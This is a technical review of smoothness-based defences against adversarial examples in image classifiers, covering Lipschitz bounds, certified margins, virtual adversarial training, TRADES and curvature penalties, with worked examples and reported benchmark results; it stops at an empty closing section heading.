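# Smoothness constraints against adversarial examples: virtual adversarial training, spectral normalisation and features on a hypersphere

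## Adversarial examples, Lipschitz constants and margins

Smoothness constraints limit how fast a neural network's output can change as its input changes, through the way the network is trained or built. They are used to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. The alteration can be too faint for a person to see. There are three main families of constraint. Virtual adversarial training smooths a classifier's predictions around each data point. Spectral normalisation and its successors limit how much the network's weights can amplify a change. Hypersphere methods fix the length of the features (the internal vector from which the network computes its final scores), the length of the weights that turn features into scores, or both.

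Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They studied image classifiers that did well on ordinary test images, and for every network and image they tried, they found a tiny change that made the network fail. They altered pictures of various objects so that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled them all "ostrich".

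### Measuring a small change

A typical classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order. A norm measures the size of a change to the input. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, such as one pixel value in an image. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make in the stated norm.

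A linear classifier with two inputs shows how the distance to the decision boundary depends on the norm. Let the score be g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3, where positive scores mean class A and negative scores mean class B. The point (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.5, so the classifier assigns it to A. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget lowers the score fastest by moving directly opposite the weight vector (3, 4). That vector has length 5, so each unit of distance lowers the score by 5, and the attacker reaches the boundary at (0.44, 0.42) after moving 0.5/5 = 0.1. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can move both coordinates by the full budget. Each unit of budget then lowers the score by 3 + 4 = 7, so a budget of 0.5/7, about 0.071, is enough to reach the boundary.

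The attacker's advantage grows with the number of inputs. The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Suppose a linear classifier gives each pixel a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1. If the attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction, the score moves by 784 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.784, although no pixel has visibly changed. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.028, 28 times less. Earlier explanations of adversarial examples were based on nonlinearity and overfitting. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave too much like linear functions, which lets small changes add up in this way.

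A robustness figure means little without its norm, because the same budget allows different amounts of change in ℓ∞ and ℓ2. If all d coordinates change by ε, the change has ℓ2 length √d·ε. CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs that much of this literature uses, has 3,072 values per image. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore allows changes of ℓ2 length up to 1.74, about twelve times the ℓ2 budget of 36/255 that is common in work on guarantees.

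### Evasion as an optimisation problem

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r, measured in the ℓ2 norm, that would make a classifier assign a chosen wrong label to an image x + r while keeping every pixel in its valid range. They could not solve this exactly for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the classifier's loss on the wrong label, and searched for the weighting that gave the smallest successful change. For an MNIST network with 1.54% test error, these changes reduced accuracy on the training images to zero with an average distortion of 0.065 per pixel. The network still classified about half of a sample of digits correctly under random noise about fifteen times larger.

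The changes also carried over between networks, so the weak directions are not just a product of one training run. The researchers trained two networks of the same shape on separate halves of the MNIST training data, made adversarial examples against one, and enlarged the distortion to 0.1 per pixel. The other network misclassified 43% of these images, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size.

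The second way to pose the problem fixes the budget and asks for the worst outcome within it. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which they first presented at a conference in 2013, wrote it for a detector with a score g(x) that is positive for malicious inputs:

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

Here x₀ is the attacker's original input, d is a distance that reflects the effort of changing it, and d_max is the largest distance allowed. The attacker makes g as low as possible instead of stopping just past the boundary, where a defender could undo the attack by shifting the threshold slightly. Biggio and colleagues solved the problem by gradient descent, taking steps that lower g and moving the input back to the edge of the permitted region whenever a step leaves it.

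Their main test was a detector for malicious PDF files that counted about 100 keywords. Adding content to a PDF is easy but deleting it tends to corrupt the file, so they measured the attack's budget in added keywords. Against a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, 5 to 10 additions nearly always sufficed. The gradient of a linear score is its weight vector at every point, so the attack adds the most influential keyword up to its cap and then moves to the next. Neural networks seemed much more robust because their score was almost flat far from the boundary, which left gradient descent with no slope to follow. Evasion became much easier once the researchers added a term that drew the search towards typical harmless files. This is an early case of gradient masking, in which an attack's gradients become useless while adversarial examples remain.

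*Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of ten years of work in the field, extends the formulation from two classes to many. It separates attacks meant to cause any misclassification from attacks meant to produce a particular wrong class.

### Lipschitz constants and the spectral norm

Both formulations exploit a score that changes quickly. The Lipschitz constant L puts a number on this. For a function F it is the largest ratio of output change to input change:

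L = the largest value of ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over all pairs x ≠ x′

The global Lipschitz constant covers all inputs, while the local constant at a point covers only inputs near it. The two-input classifier above has L = 5 everywhere in the ℓ2 norm. The global and local constants of a curved function can differ greatly. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, has a global constant of 1/4, which is its slope at zero, but its local constant near x = 5 is only about 0.007.

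For a function with many inputs and outputs, the slope at a point is a matrix called the Jacobian, which holds the derivative of every output with respect to every input. Multiplying a small change in the input by the Jacobian gives approximately the resulting change in the output. The largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector is its spectral norm, or largest singular value. The local ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian at any nearby point.

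Computing all the singular values of a large matrix is slow, so practitioners usually estimate the largest one by power iteration. Each round multiplies a vector u by the matrix W and then by its transpose Wᵀ, and rescales the result to length 1. Over repeated rounds, u approaches the direction that W stretches most. The length of Wu is the running estimate of the largest singular value. For example, if W has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), each round multiplies u by WᵀW, which has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25), before rescaling.

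| Round | Vector u | Estimate ‖Wu‖ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | 5.000 |
| 1 | (0.781, 0.625) | 6.672 |
| 2 | (0.716, 0.698) | 6.708 |

The exact answer is √45, or 6.7082, in the direction (0.707, 0.707). The other singular value of W is √5. Each round shrinks the unwanted part of u, relative to the rest, by the squared ratio of the two singular values, here 5/45 or one ninth. Convergence is slow when the two largest singular values are close. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) notes that one round per training update keeps the estimate good if it starts from the previous vector, because the weights change little at each update.

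The estimates in the table approach the true value of L from below. This is harmless in a training penalty, but Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) warn in *Lipschitz Thinking* that it is a problem in a guarantee, because underestimating L overstates the network's robustness.

### A deep network as a chain of layers

Power iteration handles one matrix, and a deep network consists of many, with nonlinear functions in between. Szegedy and colleagues treated the network as a chain in which each layer passes its output to the next. If layer k can amplify a change by at most L_k, then the whole chain can amplify it by at most the product:

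L ≤ L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K

A layer that multiplies by a weight matrix, adds a constant and applies ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) has a Lipschitz constant L_k no larger than the spectral norm of its weight matrix. This is because the constant cancels when we compare two inputs, and ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image, does not amplify changes either.

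For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues computed upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. Their product is about 790,000, excluding the normalisation layers. They noted that a small product rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist, since it is only an upper bound. They suggested penalising each layer's bound during training, and later work on spectral penalties does this.

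The bound can be loose because consecutive layers may stretch different directions most. Suppose the first layer doubles coordinate one and halves coordinate two, and the second layer does the reverse. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so L = 1, yet the product of the spectral norms is 4. The exact constant would avoid this looseness, but the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reports that computing it for a general network is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm is known and probably none exists.

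### From margin to guaranteed radius

Knowing L is useful because it turns a quantity that every classifier already produces into a guarantee. The margin M is the top logit minus the runner-up. In the ℓ2 norm, if L bounds the Lipschitz constant of the map from input to logits, then no change shorter than

M / (√2 · L)

can alter the prediction.

If the network has Lipschitz constant L, a change δ to the input moves the vector of logits by at most L‖δ‖. A movement of a given length narrows the gap between the top logit and a rival the most when it lowers the top logit by some amount a, raises the rival by the same amount, and leaves the other logits alone. That movement has length √(a² + a²) = √2·a, so a is at most L‖δ‖/√2, and the gap narrows by 2a, which is at most √2·L‖δ‖. Every rival starts at least the margin M below the top logit, so the top logit stays on top as long as √2·L‖δ‖ < M.

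For a required radius of 36/255, or about 0.141, a network with L = 1 needs a margin of √2 × 0.141, or about 0.20. A network with L = 10 needs a margin of about 2.0.

The guaranteed radius depends only on the ratio of M to L. Multiplying all the logits by ten makes both the margin and L ten times larger, so the radius stays the same. This is why confidence is a poor guide to robustness. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. For a standard ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier, the margin is 10.2 at the image itself but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. By the formula, the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least about 100. The other network is 1-Lipschitz, which means it is built so that its outputs can never change by more than its input does. At the same image, its margin is only 0.34, but its guaranteed radius is about 0.24.

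*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gave the first formal guarantees of this kind for individual inputs. It uses local Lipschitz constants, which give larger radii but are hard to compute for deep networks. Tsuzuku and colleagues used the global constant with a layer-by-layer bound, and measured how much each of these choices loosened the result. In an ordinarily trained network for 28 × 28 images, the layer-by-layer bound was about 40 times their estimate of the true global constant, while the global constant was only 1.13 times the local one. Both figures are approximate, because they estimated the true constants from the largest gradients they could find. Still, nearly all the looseness came from multiplying the layers' constants together rather than from using a global constant.

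Training can remove most of that slack. In Lipschitz-margin training, Tsuzuku and colleagues choose a target radius c and add √2·c·L to every logit except the correct one before computing the loss. The network then classifies a training example correctly only if its margin before this addition is large enough to guarantee the radius c. The layer-by-layer bound fell to 1.42 times the estimated global constant, and the median guaranteed radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. For comparison, the median adversarial change that fooled the ordinary network had length 0.97.

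These guarantees have two limits. First, they depend on the norm. An ℓ2 radius of 1.02 on a 784-pixel image protects against changes of only 0.036 per pixel if every pixel changes at once. Luo and colleagues prove a version for other norms, in which the factor √2 becomes 2 for ℓ∞, but L must then be the Lipschitz constant for that norm. Second, a prediction can be guaranteed stable and still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and that have a guaranteed radius of at least the stated budget.

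### Standard attacks and adversarial training

Attacks and guarantees both put bounds on the distance from an input to the nearest point where the label changes. A successful attack shows that this distance is at most the length of the change it found, and a guarantee shows that it is at least M/(√2·L). A failed attack gives neither bound, because a better attack might succeed.

Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then shifts every coordinate by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, in a single step. This is the best possible ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier, but only a fast, rough approximation to the best attack on a nonlinear one.

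Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, usually from a random starting point inside the budget, and brings the input back whenever a step takes it outside. It has the same basic structure as the 2013 attack on PDF detectors. More steps and random restarts make PGD stronger but slower.

DeepFool estimates the smallest change to an input that flips its label. At each step it replaces the classifier with a linear approximation and moves the input to the nearest boundary of that approximation, calculating the distance by the same division as 0.5/5 above. It repeats this until the classifier's label flips.

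The Carlini–Wagner attack also seeks a minimal change, but its optimisation is closer to that of Szegedy and colleagues. It minimises the size of the change plus a weighted penalty on the logits, which falls to zero once a wrong class has the highest logit, and it searches over values of the weight. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used it to break defensive distillation, a prominent early defence that relied on masking gradients.

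AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that need no manual tuning. Three of them use gradients. The fourth uses only the network's output scores and random search, so useless gradients do not stop it. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

In adversarial training, the network learns from adversarial examples generated against its current weights. In the standard version, an inner loop, usually PGD, searches within the perturbation budget for the input change that raises the loss most, and an outer loop adjusts the weights to lower that loss. Brau and colleagues point out that the inner search only approximates the worst case. Training therefore reduces a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, and the method does not guarantee robustness.

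### Where smoothness can enter

Adversarial training imposes no explicit smoothness constraint. The methods that impose one apply it to different parts of the network.

Some smoothness constraints act on the predictions near the data. Takeru Miyato and colleagues proposed virtual adversarial training, which penalises the change in predicted probabilities in the direction where they change most, without using labels. Hein and Andriushchenko's Cross-Lipschitz regularisation penalises how fast the differences between class scores change at the training points, and they report better robustness with little or no loss in prediction performance.

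Other methods control the layer-by-layer bound by constraining the weights. Yuichi Yoshida and Miyato proposed penalising spectral norms in 2017. That same year, Moustapha Cisse and colleagues pushed weight matrices towards orthogonality, because orthogonal matrices preserve a vector's length. In 2018, Miyato and other colleagues introduced spectral normalisation, which divides each layer's weights by an estimate of their spectral norm. They designed it to stabilise the training of image generators, and researchers later used it against adversarial examples.

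Hypersphere methods act on the last step of the network, where features become logits. In 2020, Tianyu Pang and colleagues argued for combining adversarial training with scaling the feature vector and each class's weight vector to unit length. Each logit then depends only on the angle between the two vectors, so the network cannot raise its margin by lengthening its feature vectors.

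## Smoothing the predictions around each data point: virtual adversarial training

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) smooths a classifier's predicted probabilities around each training point without directly limiting the weights. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method, and *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) tested it on larger problems. The main aim was to improve accuracy on ordinary test data, particularly when few training examples have labels. Researchers seeking robustness to attack later adopted the VAT penalty and strengthened its search for adversarial perturbations.

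### The case for smoothing one direction

Miyato and colleagues start from the belief that the outputs of most natural systems change smoothly with their inputs, so a good classifier should give nearby inputs similar probabilities. A simple way to encourage this is to add random noise to each training input and penalise any change in the prediction. However, early work on adversarial examples showed that networks trained this way can remain very sensitive in one direction. If the probabilities change quickly only in that direction, most of the random noise falls in directions where they already change slowly. VAT instead finds the direction in which the probabilities change most and smooths the classifier there.

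Adversarial training also looks for a worst direction, but it needs the correct label to compute its loss. VAT uses the classifier's current prediction at the original input as a "virtual" label and compares it with the prediction at the shifted input, so the method also works on unlabelled data. In a two-dimensional demonstration with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points, the decision boundary at first cut through clusters of points. The penalty was highest for points near the boundary, and training gradually moved the boundary into the space between clusters.

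The third argument is that VAT's penalty depends only on the predicted probabilities, not on how the model stores its parameters. Weight decay, a standard penalty that adds up the squares of all the parameters, does depend on how they are stored. If a linear model stores a weight of 8 directly, the penalty is 64. If it stores the same weight as the cube of a parameter, that parameter is 2 and the penalty is only 4, although the model computes the same function.

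In their 2015 paper, Miyato and colleagues tested these ideas on two artificial problems. Each had only 16 training points, placed on two curves and embedded in 100 dimensions. Weight decay gave clearly wrong boundaries. Random perturbations failed on one problem, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, failed on the other. Only adversarial training and VAT found the intended boundary on both.

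### The objective and its flat starting point

VAT measures the change in a prediction by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Let p(x) be the vector of class probabilities at input x. For a perturbation r,

D(r) = KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r)) = Σₖ pₖ(x) · log[pₖ(x) / pₖ(x + r)]

The virtual adversarial perturbation r_vadv is the r of ℓ2 length at most ε that maximises D(r). The training loss is the usual loss on the labelled examples plus α times the average of D(r_vadv) over all examples, labelled or not. The user chooses ε and α, though Miyato and colleagues kept α at 1 in all their benchmark experiments and tuned only ε.

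Finding r_vadv takes more than one gradient. The fast gradient sign method works because the loss on a fixed label usually has a slope at x. D has none there. It equals zero at r = 0 and cannot be negative, so r = 0 is a minimum and the gradient vanishes. The first informative term in the expansion of D is the quadratic one:

D(r) ≈ ½ rᵀHr

H is the matrix of second derivatives of D with respect to r at r = 0. Its eigenvectors are the directions that H stretches without turning, and each eigenvalue is the stretch factor in that direction. Among perturbations of length ε, the quadratic term is largest along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue λ₁, where it equals ½ε²λ₁. For small ε, the strength of the penalty therefore depends only on αε², so tuning ε alone can be enough.

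### What H contains

The structure of H follows from the softmax function. Suppose a perturbation changes the logits by a vector Δ. Putting the softmax formula into the KL divergence gives

D = log(Σₖ pₖ e^Δₖ) − Σₖ pₖΔₖ

For small Δ, the first-order terms cancel. What remains is half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the current probabilities:

D ≈ ½ [Σₖ pₖΔₖ² − (Σₖ pₖΔₖ)²] = ½ ΔᵀFΔ, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

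Here diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If J is the Jacobian of the logits, a small perturbation r changes them by Δ ≈ Jr. Substituting this gives

H = JᵀFJ

The first-order terms in Δ have cancelled, so any curvature in the logits affects D only at third order or beyond. H therefore combines J, the slope of the logits, with F, a weighting that comes from the probabilities. A change that raises every logit equally has zero variance and adds nothing to D, since it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

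The formula agrees with the 2015 paper for the special case of logistic regression, where Miyato and colleagues give the penalty as approximately ½p(1 − p)ε²‖θ‖² for weight vector θ and predicted probability p. As an example, a sigmoid can turn the score of the two-input linear classifier with weights (3, 4) into the probability of class A. At the point (0.5, 0.5) the score is 0.5, so p is 0.622 and λ₁ is 0.235 × 25, or about 5.9. With ε = 0.1, the quadratic formula predicts D = 0.0294. The exact value is 0.0303 for a step towards the decision boundary and 0.0280 for a step away from it. The factor p(1 − p) shrinks as the prediction becomes more confident, so the penalty also depends on the scale of the logits.

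This example shows a weakness of using the quadratic approximation to imitate an attacker. The approximation gives r and −r the same value, so it identifies the most sensitive line through x but not which direction along that line leads to an error. A virtual adversarial perturbation can therefore make the classifier more confident in its correct answer.

### Power iteration with finite differences

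For a CIFAR-10 image, H would have more than nine million entries, and the cost of computing its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of inputs. Power iteration needs only the product of H with a vector d, and a difference between two gradients supplies it:

Hd ≈ [∇D(ξd) − ∇D(0)] / ξ = ∇D(ξd) / ξ

The second gradient drops out because it is zero. Miyato and colleagues set ξ to 10⁻⁶. One training update then works as follows.

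1. Compute the probabilities p(x) for each input in the batch and hold them fixed as the target.
2. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
3. Compute the gradient of D at r = ξd and rescale it to length 1. This is the new d. Repeat this step K times.
4. Set r_vadv = εd.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the supervised loss plus α·D(r_vadv), treating r_vadv as a constant.

Step 3 takes K backpropagations and step 5 takes two, one for each part of the loss, so the total is K + 2. With K = 1, training takes at most about three times as much computation as it does without the penalty.

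Holding r_vadv constant is a simplification, since it depends on the weights. Miyato and colleagues tried to include this dependence, but its derivative was so erratic that the penalty stopped working well. Holding the target fixed also improved their results, and on unlabelled data it can be essential. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) used a similar penalty without holding the target fixed, and their network learned to predict equal probabilities for every class on the unlabelled images, which is perfectly smooth but useless for classifying them.

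A single iteration can bring d close to the direction of greatest curvature. Suppose H has eigenvalues 9 and 1 along the two coordinate axes, and d starts at (1, 1)/√2. The curvature dᵀHd is 5, which is also the average over all directions. One iteration moves d to (9, 1)/√82, where the curvature is (81 × 9 + 1 × 1)/82 = 8.90; the maximum is 9.

With many inputs, the difference in curvature between a chosen direction and a random one becomes far larger. F gives zero for an equal change to all logits, so with ten classes it has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, and so does H. Suppose that for an image with 3,072 values, H has one eigenvalue of 9 and eight of 1, and the rest are zero. The average curvature over random directions is then 17/3,072, or about 0.006. The first multiplication by H removes every part of d that lies in the 3,063 directions with zero eigenvalues. If d started with equal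 components along the other nine, its curvature after one iteration is 8.28.

### The experiments of 2017

To test how much choosing the perturbation's direction helps, Miyato and colleagues compared VAT with random perturbation training, the same procedure with K = 0. The latter penalises the change in the prediction under a random perturbation of length ε. For small ε, this amounts to penalising the sum of H's eigenvalues, whereas VAT penalises the largest. The table gives error rates, in per cent, on unmodified test images. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs.

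| Data and number of labels | No smoothing penalty | Random perturbations | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 | 1.11 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 6.67 | 6.30 | 5.81 |
| MNIST, 100 | – | 6.81 | 1.36 |
| SVHN, 1,000 | – | 8.41 | 6.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | – | 18.56 | 14.87 |

The benefit on CIFAR-10 is modest when every image has a label and much larger when only 4,000 do. The network was ordinary even for its time, and DenseNet, a much deeper design, already had an error of 3.46% on the fully labelled task. But VAT set records with few labels. Adding a second penalty that favours confident predictions, along with shifted and mirrored training images, reduced the CIFAR-10 error with 4,000 labels to 10.55%.

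More power iterations did not reduce the error. With 4,000 labels and a larger network, it was 14.18% for K = 1, 14.19% for K = 2 and 14.25% for K = 4. Miyato and colleagues concluded that λ₁ must be much larger than the second eigenvalue in their networks, and warned that this might not hold for other data or models. The small number of nonzero eigenvalues also helps explain why one iteration is enough, since one multiplication removes nearly all of the irrelevant directions.

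VAT might also have performed better because its gradients are less noisy than those of random perturbations. To check this, the researchers averaged the gradients from nine random perturbations at each update on MNIST, which reduced the noise to about VAT's level early in training, and tuned α only for random perturbations. VAT still did better. This supports their view that VAT's advantage comes from smoothing in the worst direction, at least for accuracy on that task.

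### What the robustness test left open

The 2017 paper's one robustness experiment compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with VAT and one without. The researchers generated virtual adversarial examples from each network and tested both networks on both sets. At perturbation lengths around 1, where people could still recognise the images, the VAT-trained network made far fewer mistakes on both sets.

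The perturbations in this test came from the same procedure that VAT uses in training. That procedure does not use the correct label, does not update the perturbation's direction after leaving the neighbourhood of x, and limits the perturbation's size in the ℓ2 norm. The experiment therefore does not show how VAT-trained networks respond to an attacker who takes many steps, aims at a wrong class or has an ℓ∞ budget. The choice of ε is another reason for doubt, because the value that gave the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost totally corrupted the images. It was suited to improving generalisation, not to keeping the changes invisible.

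A weak attack can make an undefended network seem much more robust than it is. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Its accuracy was 38.0% under the single-step FGSM attack but only 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD.

### TRADES: the same penalty with a stronger search

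TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, keeps VAT's comparison of two predictions and replaces the one-step search. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived it by splitting the errors that an attacker can cause into two parts. Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to succeed. In the KL form that practitioners generally use, training minimises

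cross-entropy(p(x), y) + β · max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r)) over ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε

The first term, the usual loss on the correct label y, targets natural error. The second penalises changes in the prediction, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. A larger β gives more robustness but usually lowers accuracy. Zhang and colleagues proved that a penalty of this kind bounds the robust error in two-class problems, and that the bound cannot be improved in the worst case. They call the extension to many classes heuristic.

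The gradient of the KL term is zero at x, so TRADES starts from a tiny random shift, as VAT does. It then runs PGD on this term, with ten steps in the standard CIFAR-10 version. The later gradients are computed at points away from x, so they contain information about the function that H does not. The search can therefore follow a curved path to a large change in the prediction, whereas VAT extrapolates from the behaviour at x.

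On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), TRADES reached 84.92% accuracy on unmodified images and 56.61% under a 20-step PGD attack. Standard adversarial training reached 47.04% under the 20-step attack. Raising the number of steps to 1,000 lowered the accuracy of TRADES only to 56.43%. The network therefore classified at least 28% of the images correctly without the attack but incorrectly with it. A TRADES entry won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which had about 2,000 submissions and let attackers see only the predicted labels.

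Zhang and colleagues also tested stability training, an older method that adds Gaussian noise to each input and penalises the change in the output. The trained model's accuracy was 94.64% on unmodified images and 0.15% under the 20-step attack. Random perturbations had provided part of VAT's improvement in ordinary accuracy, but in this test they gave almost no protection against an attacker.

Training on a KL penalty still carries risks even with a stronger search. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset and changed only the random seed. One typical run scored 24.4% under ten steps of PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another looked more robust under PGD, at 28.7%, but scored only 10.4% under AutoAttack. The gradient-free attack in AutoAttack alone cut its accuracy to 12.2%. Gradient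 masking is the likely explanation, because an attack that doesn't use gradients beat one that does.

Seven of the ten runs with these settings (β = 3 and batches of 256 images) showed this large gap. All ten did when β was 1, and none did when β was 6. Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the structure of the penalty, in which an inner search pushes two predictions apart and an outer step pulls them together, without using the correct label. The network can lower the penalty by making the search fail instead of becoming smoother, so a low value of such a penalty is evidence of smoothness only if the search works. During unstable periods, the network's training accuracy on attacked images sometimes exceeded its accuracy on clean ones.

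### Smoothness from unlabelled images

Because the KL term needs no labels, unlabelled images can also be used to train for robustness. One adversarially trained network classified 87% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but only 46% under attack, so most of its failures under attack came from predictions that the attack changed. Uesato and colleagues reasoned that unlabelled images could help stabilise predictions, even without showing which predictions are correct. They call the resulting method unsupervised adversarial training.

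Its "online target" version minimises VAT's penalty with ten steps of PGD in place of one power iteration. For the comparison, the researchers adapted VAT to an ℓ∞ budget by using a single FGSM step. On CIFAR-10, with 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled images and a budget of 8/255, the ten-step version was 6.4 percentage points more accurate under attack than this VAT baseline. On SVHN, with 1,000 labelled and 60,000 unlabelled images and a smaller budget of 0.01, the difference was 1.6 points. The ten-step version beat training without unlabelled data by 12.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.9 on SVHN, which implies that the VAT baseline also improved on such training, by about 6.5 and 15.3 points.

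The attack in this comparison was a 20-step version of FGSM. Uesato and colleagues also had a much stronger attack, MultiTargeted, which tries each wrong class separately with many restarts, but they used it only on other models. Their best network scored 63.65% under the 20-step attack and 56.30% under MultiTargeted. The comparison with VAT is good evidence that a longer inner search helps, but the VAT baseline's accuracy under MultiTargeted is unknown.

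They also ran into the direction problem caused by the quadratic approximation. If the random starting shift makes the network more confident in its predicted class, following the gradient of the KL divergence raises that confidence further. Their inner search therefore treats the predicted class as the correct label and attacks it directly, while the penalty remains a KL divergence.

A second version fixes the targets in advance. A classifier trained on the labelled images assigns a label to each unlabelled one, and ordinary adversarial training then uses those labels. Combining the two versions gave 54.1% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 55.5% for a network trained with the true labels of all the images. Even when 48% of the assigned labels were wrong, the fixed-target version beat training on the labelled images alone by 6.3 points, which fits the idea that the unlabelled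 images mainly help by making the predictions smoother. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a similar scheme based on TRADES, in which the KL term compares the prediction on an attacked unlabelled image with that of a separately trained standard classifier.

### Penalising curvature and departures from linearity

Another group of methods smooths the loss on the correct label instead of the predicted probabilities. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a few extra rounds of training on adversarial examples sharply reduced the curvature of the loss as a function of the input. They then built a penalty, CURE, that reduces curvature without adversarial examples, to test whether the lower curvature was a cause of robustness or a side effect.

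They first worked out how curvature affects the distance to an error. Let g be the gradient of the loss at x, ν the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives, and c the amount by which the loss must rise before the label flips. If a quadratic function describes the loss well, the smallest successful perturbation has length at least

(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, this minimum distance is close to 1 when the curvature is almost zero. It falls to 0.5 for ν = 4 and 0.33 for ν = 12. The bound is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. In practice, the two directions were fairly close. The cosine of the angle between them averaged 0.43 in an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning.

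This curvature is closely related to VAT's H. For the cross-entropy loss, the matrix of second derivatives is JᵀFJ plus a term for the curvature of the logits. In a ReLU network the logits are piecewise linear, so the extra term is zero and the matrix equals H at almost every point. CURE, however, compares the gradient at x with the gradient a finite distance h away, in a direction likely to have high curvature, and penalises the squared difference. This also captures bends between the linear pieces, which an exact second derivative at x does not capture.

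CURE raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 from zero to 36.3% on one CIFAR-10 network and 41.4% on a wider one. Adversarial training achieved 43.7% and 45.8%. Low curvature thus accounts for much of the benefit of adversarial training, but not all. This is consistent with the view of Goodfellow and colleagues, who attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear. A linear function is easy to attack if its slope is steep, whereas a loss with a gentle slope and little curvature cannot rise far within a small budget.

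Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, made that reasoning into a training method. They define γ as the largest gap, within the budget, between the loss ℓ and its linear approximation at x:

γ = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The change in the loss for any allowed δ is then at most |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| + γ. The local linearity regulariser penalises both the slope and the departure from linearity at the δ where the linear approximation is worst. Finding this δ still requires an inner search, but the search needs few steps.

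In CIFAR-10 networks, γ was around 0.1 when the inner search of adversarial training used four or more PGD steps, but around 10 when it used only one or two. The shorter searches left the loss surface so twisted that it caused gradient masking. Qin and colleagues did not measure γ for VAT, but its search is just as short.

They also used several methods to train networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, and tested them with increasingly strong attacks whose perturbations were limited to 8/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

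| Training method | No attack | Weak attack | Strong attack | Very strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11 | 56.76 | 53.96 | 48.79 |
| CURE | 84.31 | 48.56 | 47.28 | 45.43 |
| TRADES | 87.40 | 51.63 | 50.46 | 49.48 |
| Local linearity | 86.83 | 54.24 | 52.99 | 51.13 |

Adversarial training comes first under the weak attack but third under the very strong one, losing 8 points, while the three methods with explicit smoothness penalties lose only 2 to 3. Weak attacks therefore overstate the robustness of the smoother networks less, although these networks are not always more robust, since CURE comes last. On ImageNet, where the images are much larger, local linearity regularisation reached 47% accuracy at a budget of 4/255 and trained five times faster than adversarial training.

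### Lipschitz ratios, image transformations and word embeddings

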